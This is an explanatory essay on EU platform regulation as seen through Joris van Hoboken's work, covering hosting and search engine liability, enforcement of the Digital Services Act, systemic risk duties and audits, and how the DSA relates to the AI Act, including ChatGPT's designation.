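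The Court of Justice later took a position close to what van Hoboken's account of ranking would suggest. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), it held that indexing videos automatically, offering a search function and recommending videos based on a user's profile do not in themselves show that a platform knows of particular illegal videos. A more recent judgment, *WebGroup Czech Republic and Others*, is hard to reconcile with van Hoboken's account. According to the law firm RPC's summary in *The hosting defence*, a provider that has used an algorithm to set the conditions of display in advance, such as the order of priority, exercises control over the content and cannot rely on the exemption, even if automation keeps it unaware of what the content is. Read broadly, the judgment would remove the exemption from nearly every service with a recommender system.

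Data protection law has also narrowed the safe harbour. In *Russmedia* (December 2025), an unknown user of a Romanian classified-ads site had posted a false advertisement, with a woman's photographs and telephone number, that presented her as offering sexual services. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would normally satisfy Article 14. The Court held that the site was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, that it should have checked advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and that it could not rely on the safe harbour to avoid its duties under the GDPR.

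### Search engines between takedown and immunity

Ordinary search results raised a more basic problem, because the directive had safe harbours only for access, caching and hosting, and a search engine does not obviously provide any of these services to the author of a page it links to. Van Hoboken (2009) described the problem in *Legal Space for Innovative Ordering*, a year before *Google France*. He called search engines and similar services "selection intermediaries" and argued that they often link to unlawful material because their editorial models are open, meaning that they take in pages nobody has vetted. In his view, EU law took too little account of what they add to the free flow of information. It left their liability to national rules, which varied. Austria gave search engines roughly the protection of an access provider, Spain gave them roughly that of a host, and many other countries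 had no special rule.

In chapter 9 of his thesis, van Hoboken rejected the two main existing models for limiting search engines' liability. One was notice-and-takedown, which US copyright law has applied to search engines since 1998. Under it, a search engine keeps its protection if it removes a link after a complaint. The other was the broad immunity in Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others supply, with exceptions such as copyright and federal crime.

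Notice-and-takedown has the same flaw as in the dentist's case, and it is worse with search engines. The hosting company has a paying customer who will be angry if his page disappears, but a search engine usually has no contract with the sites it indexes and loses almost nothing by dropping one. There is evidence that complainants exploit this, or are at least careless. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample from more than 108 million copyright requests, most of them to Google's search engine, and reported in 2016 that nearly 30% were of questionable validity.

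Section 230 avoids this but leaves the victim with little recourse. Even if a court has found that the page about the dentist is false, a search engine with that immunity can keep listing it first under her name. In van Hoboken's terms, notice-and-takedown neglects the claims of publishers and users, while blanket immunity gives the engine a freedom that does not necessarily serve either group. A middle course might oblige the engine to act once a court has ruled on the page, or when the illegality is plain. But court proceedings are slow and expensive, and someone whose intimate photographs are circulating can't wait a year for a judgment, so any workable version would need a fast track for such cases.

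By 2018, it had also become hard to say what counted as a host. *Hosting intermediary services and illegal content online* (van Eijk, Poort and colleagues, 2018), a short study that van Hoboken wrote with three colleagues for the European Commission, examined which services could invoke Article 14. It proposed a new classification of hosting services for policymakers, reviewed the disputes over the article's scope in the Court's case law, and examined how each kind of service earns its money, which affects a service's incentive to find illegal content. A marketplace that takes a commission earns a little on each bottle of counterfeit perfume a customer sells, while a web host that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra, but Article 14 does not distinguish between them. *Study on redefining 'hosting' under article 14*, published by the Government of the Netherlands in 2020, described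 the framework as seemingly outdated and unfit for its purpose.

### What the DSA kept and changed

The DSA keeps the three safe harbours almost word for word in Articles 4, 5 and 6, and repeats the ban on general monitoring in Article 8. In *To Host or Not to Host*, van de Kerkhof writes that lawyers generally read the exemption as unchanged. He finds this unsatisfactory because large hosts now have sophisticated moderation systems and a central place in public debate, and he explores ways to narrow the exemption.

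The Digital Services Act makes some real changes. Under Article 6, a marketplace has no safe harbour from claims under consumer law if it presents a trader's product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace itself was selling it. Under Article 7, a provider such as a moderated forum does not lose protection solely because it looks for illegal content on its own initiative, in good faith and with care. But a moderator who reads an unlawful post still acquires knowledge of it, so the forum must then act.

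The DSA also adds procedural rules to the safe harbour. Under Article 16, a notice gives a host knowledge only if a careful provider could see from it that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The dentist's bare complaint would probably fail that test, and the hosting company could wait for better evidence. If it removes the page, Article 17 requires it to give the customer its reasons. Users of the larger online platforms can also complain to the platform or go to an out-of-court dispute body.

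Search engines gained less from this. The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service, but *Categories of intermediary services*, a list from the Czech telecoms regulator CTU, places it separately from access, caching and hosting, the only three services with a safe harbour. The legislators didn't say which of the three a search engine belongs to. Paid search listings count as hosting, as the Finnish regulator Traficom explains, so the law is clearer about advertisements on a results page than about the unpaid results below them. The gap van Hoboken identified in 2009 is still there, and the courts will have to fill it.

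### From legislation to enforcement

Users have more difficulty getting these rules enforced than with the rules themselves. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that the DSA's most prominent provisions set special rules for the biggest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only the Commission can enforce the extra duties on these services, and it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Digital Services Coordinators in each member state enforce the rest of the Act. The coordinator in the country where a company has its EU base takes the lead, which for many American companies means the Irish one.

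Van Hoboken is on the core team of the DSA Observatory, a research project at IViR that follows how the Digital Services Act (DSA) works in practice. In the autumn of 2022, the Observatory held an online symposium with Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law. The editors called their opening essay "The DSA has been published: now the difficult bit begins". According to the Observatory's *New open-access e-book "Putting the DSA into Practice"* (2023), the symposium's fifteen essays came out as a book on 17 February 2023, the first important date for platforms under the Act. Van Hoboken, Quintais and colleagues (2023) edited the book, and its themes, listed in the subtitle, are enforcement, access to justice and global implications.

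In the book, Ilaria Buri, one of its editors, described the Commission as a regulator with conflicting policy objectives, since it proposes laws, negotiates trade and runs industrial policy, and now also polices individual platforms. Pietro Ortolani observed that the DSA puts procedure before substance, as it gives users several ways to contest a decision but has few rules on which content should stay up. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, wrote that other governments may copy the DSA without the courts and institutions that restrain its use in Europe, and that smaller platforms may struggle with the cost.

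### What users can win in court

One answer to doubts about the Commission is to let others enforce the law too. *Pathways to Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, a report van Hoboken wrote with Paddy Leerssen, Anna van Duin and others, examines when individuals, campaign groups and consumer organisations can take a platform to court themselves. Leerssen, van Duin and van Hoboken developed the argument in a journal article, *Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), which connects it to older European doctrines of contract and tort.

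Much depends on direct effect. A provision of EU law has direct effect if it is clear and unconditional enough for a person to rely on it before a national court. Without it, a claimant needs a detour, such as arguing that a platform which ignored the DSA also broke its contract or acted negligently. The report compares four provisions of the DSA (whose Article 14 has nothing to do with Article 14 of the old directive):

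| DSA article | What it requires | Prospects in court |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | A service must respect users' fundamental rights when it enforces its terms | Strong; among the clearest grounds for a direct claim |
| 25 | A platform may not design its interface to deceive or manipulate users | Strong, but the claimant must show standing, and data protection or consumer law may already cover the design |
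| 35 | The largest services must reduce the systemic risks they cause | Weaker; mainly as support for a contract or tort claim, or for damages after a regulator's finding |
| 40(12) | The largest services must give researchers access to public data | Strong, but it is unclear which conditions researchers must first meet |

The ordering makes sense because private litigation is strongest for individual grievances. A judge can decide whether a platform disregarded a user's freedom of expression when it suspended her, because the user is before the court and the decision is documented. Whether a company has done enough about risks to public debate across a continent is a policy question with no obvious plaintiff, so enforcing the Act's broadest duties remains largely up to the Commission.

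Bits of Freedom, van Hoboken's former organisation, sued Meta for resetting users' choice of feed, and the case shows what a group can achieve in court. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in summary proceedings on 2 October 2025. Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right to set a chronological feed* that Meta had to preserve a user's choice when the user closed the app or moved to another section of it.

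Bits of Freedom had sued before the national election of 29 October 2025, arguing that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they see and why. The judge ruled in its favour and gave Meta two weeks to change its apps, a deadline that fell just before the election. Meta said this was impossible, and the appeal court granted it a limited postponement, as Bits of Freedom (2025) announced the day before the vote. Meta changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, after the election, according to the DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026).

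Meta also appealed on the substance, asking the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to annul the order and dismiss the claims, and Bits of Freedom cross-appealed (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). The court upheld the order on 10 March 2026. Meta had complied by then but said it would challenge the ruling further, as Reuters reported in *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

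It took five months to get from filing to a working button, which is slow for an election but fast for platform regulation. The order covers only the Netherlands, so Instagram users in Belgium gained nothing from it. Brandstätter (2026), in *Big Tech is seeing lawsuits stack up over EU digital rules*, warned that such suits could produce inconsistent obligations across the EU. Van Hoboken made the same complaint about search engine liability in 2009, and it has some force here. National courts can refer questions to the Court of Justice, but a judge in urgent proceedings will seldom want to wait more than a year for the answer.

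### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission took its first decision against a company for breaking the DSA, fining Elon Musk's X €120 million for three breaches. X misled users about which accounts were genuine by selling its blue "verified" checkmark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were. Its public archive of advertisements lacked required information, such as who had paid for them, and was too slow to be of much use. X also put unnecessary obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted its public data. The rules it broke concern design and transparency, two of the areas where van Hoboken and his co-authors thought private claims, too, were promising.

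Van Hoboken discussed the decision and its politics with Hendrix (2025) in a podcast interview, *Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk's X*. By the day after the decision, Musk was calling for the abolition of the EU. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people, and later that month the United States barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the DSA, from entering the country. In February 2026, X asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, a blog post listed among IViR's publications, considers geopolitics as a factor in the Commission's choices about enforcing the rules on systemic risk.

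American critics call the DSA a censorship law. In a July 2025 report, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee argued that its vague duties and large fines push platforms to suppress lawful opinions, and that platforms do so worldwide because one set of rules is simpler. That criticism is wrong about the X decision, because none of the three breaches concerned a post that X had left up, and X can make its checkmark accurate and its advertising archive complete without removing anyone's speech.

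The objection is stronger against other uses of the Act. In August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X, Breton published a letter reminding him of X's duties under the DSA and of the risk that harmful content would spread. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with his colleagues. No penalty followed, but a company that faces a fine of up to 6% of its turnover can't easily ignore a hint from the institution that would impose it. Buri had seen this danger in making a political body the regulator.

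Van Hoboken's theory of free expression would distinguish these two episodes fairly sharply. A duty to tell users the truth about who is verified limits X's freedom, but it has a legal basis and serves the people who rely on the service. Pressure over a single broadcast by a presidential candidate is state interference with speakers and listeners through an intermediary, and Article 10 of the Convention requires a much stronger justification for that. The DSA's defenders therefore have to answer the charge of censorship separately for each use of the Act.

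### The 2026 evaluation

On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a public call for evidence on how the DSA is working, as part of an evaluation the Act requires. According to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026), it will cover the range of services under the Act, its relation to other EU laws, and procedures such as notices, internal complaints and out-of-court disputes. The Commission could use the first topic to clarify where search engines fit among those services, and the second to clarify how much of the hosting safe harbour remains after *Russmedia*. The call closes on 22 January 2027, and the Commission aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

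## Systemic risk under the Digital Services Act and the AI Act

The DSA's duties on systemic risk, which private claimants can do least to enforce, apply only to very large platforms and search engines and form a yearly cycle. Article 34 requires a company to assess the risks to society that arise from the design, operation or use of its service, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. The company must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance (Article 37) and give the Commission and researchers access to data (Article 40).

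Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

1. the spread of illegal content;
2. harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and media pluralism;
3. harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
4. gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

A company must also assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. TikTok did not do this in 2024 for TikTok Lite Rewards, which gave users points for watching videos, and it withdrew the programme from the EU after the Commission intervened.

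### False but lawful speech

These duties are hard to apply to disinformation because much of it is lawful. Ó Fathaigh, Buijs and van Hoboken point out in *The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act* (2025) that no article of the DSA mentions disinformation. The word appears only in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles.

Suppose a TikTok video falsely claims that the government will cancel next month's election. In Malta this may be a crime, because the Criminal Code punishes people who maliciously spread false news likely to alarm the public. The DSA treats anything that breaks a member state's law as illegal, so a Maltese authority can order TikTok to act against the video, and anyone can report it. TikTok must prioritize reports from "trusted flaggers", which can include police units.

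In a country without such a law, those rules don't apply to the video, but the risk duties still do. TikTok must assess how its service affects elections, and recital 84 extends this to misleading content that is not illegal. The authors note that, on a strict reading, disinformation can contribute to a systemic risk but is not one itself. TikTok therefore has to consider how its recommender system affects the election, separately from whether this video should stay up. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and lists eleven kinds, from changing the recommender system to labelling deepfakes. The list does not include a general duty to delete lawful falsehoods.

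The pressure to delete comes from softer instruments. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend adding fact-checking labels, making false content less prominent and cutting off its advertising income. Formally these are recommendations, but the Commission announced that a company that departed from them must prove its own measures equally effective. The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began in 2018 as a voluntary code and became part of the DSA framework on 1 July 2025. Its signatories promise to enforce policies that limit the spread of false information, which they do partly by deleting content. TikTok reported removing more than a quarter of a million videos in the EU before the 2024 European elections, and YouTube almost 19,000. Both companies removed the videos under their own rules, so many were presumably lawful.

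The authors acknowledge that the DSA also helps users whose posts are removed, since platforms must respect fundamental rights when they enforce their terms, but they are more worried about the Commission. In October 2023, after the Hamas attacks on Israel, Commissioner Thierry Breton wrote publicly to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about disinformation. He gave them 24 hours to answer and reminded them that penalties could follow. Twenty-eight civil society groups objected that he was treating disinformation as if it were illegal content.

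Ó Fathaigh and colleagues compare such letters with *Karastelev and Others v. Russia* (2020), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that an official warning can interfere with freedom of expression, and that the law behind it needs clear criteria to prevent arbitrary use. They doubt that the DSA adequately limits what the Commission may do about disinformation, though they do not call its letters unlawful. The comparison is imperfect, because the Russian authorities had warned activists about their own protest, while Breton wrote to companies about other people's posts. This difference could make the letters a greater threat to freedom of expression, since a company like TikTok has much less reason to defend a user's video in court than an activist has to defend her own words.

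Companies have also claimed freedom of expression for themselves. Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform, lost in the EU's General Court in November 2025, and has appealed. According to Peers, the court accepted that the duty to offer recommendations without profiling limits Amazon's own freedom of expression. It found the limit justified because Amazon may still offer profiled recommendations, and because European human rights law protects commercial expression less than political expression. In *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice had recognised only an economic interest in Google's ranking. The Amazon judgment concerns a shop, but it follows the order of reasoning van Hoboken proposed for search engines in 2012, recognising the company's expression first and then assessing whether the limit is proportionate.

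### What the reports and audits have shown

The Commission designated the first nineteen services in April 2023, and they published their first risk assessments and audits in late 2024. The DSA Observatory discussed the assessments at a workshop in March 2025. Jóźwiak reports in *The DSA’s Systemic Risk Framework* that companies had started from Article 34's four groups of risk but used inconsistent methods and made little effort to define systemic risk. They also had not looked at how risks pass between platforms, although a false story that starts on X may do most of its damage on TikTok.

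In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert reviewed all nineteen audits, seventeen of them by EY, Deloitte and KPMG. He found that auditors mainly checked whether a company had a documented process for assessing risks, and seldom whether its conclusions were sound. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors declined to give an opinion on some of the risk duties because the Commission was already investigating. An industry group of audit firms had recommended this, partly because the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen.

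X's auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored that advice and was the only auditor to find that a company had failed its risk duties. Among other things, FTI criticised how X had assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way of reducing risk. FTI thought leaving the posts up might also create risk, and that X should have assessed both effects. X refused to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO belonged to the industry group and gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating.

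Albert's suspicion of "audit capture" seems reasonable, although the DSA does not oblige a company to keep its auditor and other EU rules on auditing require rotation. If auditors stay silent during an investigation and any appeals, the public may go without an independent opinion for years in the cases where it would be most useful.

A company can repeat the cycle without learning from it. Meta identified fraudulent advertisements as a risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged over its first four annual reports, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). These advertisements typically used AI-generated images of public figures who seemed to have grown rich from an investment. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had neither assessed this risk properly nor done enough about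 it. Meta can respond before any final decision.

The Commission had earlier reached a preliminary view that AliExpress had not properly assessed the risk of illegal products. In February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach over features such as infinite scroll, which it thought could put users into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

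In principle, outsiders can compare these reports from year to year, but Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe them as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their outlet built an AI search tool to help people use them. Yearly reporting is also slow. HIIG's *Symposium* (2026), the invitation to a Berlin conference the Observatory co-hosted this December, refers to fast-moving crises that exposed the limits of a regime "designed for slower timescales".

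Researchers need a company's data to check its account. Article 40(12) gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, a right to public data. Article 40(4) also covers internal data, such as what a recommender system showed to different groups of users. To get it, a researcher applies to the Digital Services Coordinator in the company's EU home country. She must show that she is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and needs it to study systemic risks or the measures against them.

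The detailed rules for access to internal data took effect only in October 2025, nearly a year after the companies published their first reports. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, is using these rules to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok broke the rules on access to public data.

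### Who makes the political choices

Rachel Griffin, a scholar of platform law, objects to the design of the whole scheme. In *Governing Platforms through Corporate Risk Management* (2025), she argues that it presents political questions as technical ones and leaves them to corporate risk managers, who apply their employers' methods and priorities.

Suppose a platform finds that angry posts about politics drive other people out of discussions. It could demote such posts, showing them to fewer users, and more people might then take part. But protest movements are often angry, and they would lose much of their audience. How to weigh these effects is a political question. In a risk assessment, it may become a line in a table that rates the risk to "civic discourse" as medium, lists demotion as the remedy and rates the remaining risk as low.

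Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, reads both the DSA and the AI Act as leaving companies to decide which risks to reduce and how, under the Commission's supervision. Griffin has also criticised the Commission's role, writing that the "breadth and vagueness" of Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA give it wide discretion. On her account, then, a company and a regulator make the choice about angry posts without a parliamentary vote.

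Defenders of the scheme can reply that companies made these choices long before the DSA, usually in secret. The Act makes them give reasons, pay an auditor to check those reasons and let researchers test them. In the book on the DSA that van Hoboken co-edited, Nicolo Zingales welcomed this as "meta-regulation", in which the state supervises how companies regulate themselves. The main alternative, detailed laws on which lawful opinions platforms should promote, would threaten free expression more. Martin Husovec has argued that the Commission may not use the risk duties to create new bans on lawful content, which only legislators can adopt.

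This is a good answer to anyone who wants to abolish the scheme. But it holds only if somebody outside the company can tell whether the risk manager's rating of "low" is justified, and X's change of auditor gives some reason to doubt that. Researcher access looks more promising, partly because the company neither chooses nor pays the researcher.

### The AI Act's meaning of systemic risk

The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. It defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models and significantly affect the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

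| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | High capabilities, presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations; the Commission can also designate a model, partly on the basis of its reach |
| Where the risk arises | In a service and the way people use it | In a model's capabilities and their spread to other products |
| Example | A recommender system that floods voters with false stories | A model that helps someone make a biological weapon |
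| Outside checks | A yearly audit and access for researchers | Supervision by the Commission's AI Office, with no equivalent yearly audit or right of access |

A model can therefore pose a systemic risk under the AI Act even if hardly anyone uses it, while the DSA's strictest duties don't apply to a social network with 44 million users in the EU, however harmful it is.

Palumbo argues that the two laws' concepts of systemic risk are more similar than they look, because both laws protect much the same interests and "society as a whole" could cover almost anything. That may be right about the definitions, but the laws differ more in practice. Companies that sign the AI Act's Code of Practice must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation has an obvious counterpart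 in platforms' DSA reports.

### A model inside a search engine

Google Search is a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, and a general-purpose model generates its AI Overviews. If that model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, the duties in both laws concern the same summaries.

Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, a company that embeds a model in a very large service and complies with the DSA's risk duties is presumed to have also met the corresponding duties of the AI Act. The presumption fails if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

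A summary that gives the wrong date for an election is a risk to electoral processes, so it belongs in Google's DSA assessment. If the summaries answer questions so fully that people stop visiting news sites, the risk is to media pluralism, which Article 34 also covers. Under the recital, Google presumably doesn't have to assess either risk again under the AI Act. But if the model can also give a skilled user real help in making a pathogen more dangerous, Google would need to assess the model under the AI Act too. That ability comes from the model's training and would remain if Google removed the model from its search engine and sold access to software developers instead, so an assessment of Google Search could easily miss it.

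The recital does not specify who must identify the additional risks. The presumption also appears only in a recital, which can guide judges in interpreting a law but cannot create binding rules. If a search company rents its model from a developer, the DSA's duties fall on the search company and the AI Act's duties for models fall on the developer. It would be odd if the developer could rely on its customer's risk assessment, especially one that considers only search.

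In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that puts the Commission in charge of supervising AI systems that are part of a very large service or themselves qualify as one. The preamble makes the DSA's duties on assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry", but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. However, information obtained under one law can be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Google, for example, could prevent the Commission from using information from a DSA investigation to enforce the AI Act.

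### ChatGPT and the delayed duties

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the DSA's strictest duties (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

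The designation fits only part of what people do with ChatGPT. OpenAI counted 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but a user can also chat with the model without searching the web. Asking ChatGPT for today's election news counts as using a search engine, but asking it for advice about depression may not, even though Article 34 includes risks to mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must assess, but the question is still open. The AI Act's duties for models do not depend on whether ChatGPT has searched the web, so they could cover part of this gap.

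Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus delayed the AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems. These now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were delayed partly because the bodies writing the technical standards had missed their deadlines, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies to the Code of Practice, but following the code does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

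### Van Hoboken on AI

Van Hoboken seems to have said little in public about the AI Act. His comments on recent EU digital law have mostly been about platforms, and the Observatory's posts on risk and audits express their authors' views. His colleague Paddy Leerssen wrote one of these posts in 2024, on how the DSA and the AI Act overlap for image generators built into social media.

*The Algorithmic Learning Deficit* (2021), a chapter with Svetlana Yakovleva, is his clearest contribution on AI and predates the AI Act. It is about AI under data protection law and trade law. Trade negotiators have tended to favour liberalising the flow of data across borders. The EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the GDPR restricts transfers to countries that protect such data less well. A trading partner can challenge these restrictions as disguised protectionism, and the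 EU then has to show that they fit the exceptions in its trade agreements.

AI complicates this because a company can export what it has learned from data without exporting the data. Suppose an American company trains a model in Ireland on the voices of European customers and sends only the model to California. If nobody can recover personal data from the model, the GDPR's transfer rules probably do not apply to it, even though most of the commercial value has left with it. The "deficit" in the chapter's title is presumably an analogy with a trade deficit, since a region supplies data and buys services that others have built by learning from it. Rules that apply only to personal data would not correct this imbalance, nor would a trade agreement that only allowed more data to flow.

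How van Hoboken would judge ChatGPT has to be inferred from his work on search. When ChatGPT searches the web and chooses which sources to cite, it selects and ranks other people's information. Under his theory, that choice would probably count as editorial, and the DSA's risk duties would be limits that need justification. When ChatGPT answers without searching, there may be no identifiable publisher whose claim to an audience could be weighed against OpenAI's. His theory is based on the relationship between publishers, users and a service that connects them, so it would need some reworking to cover a service that writes the answer itself.
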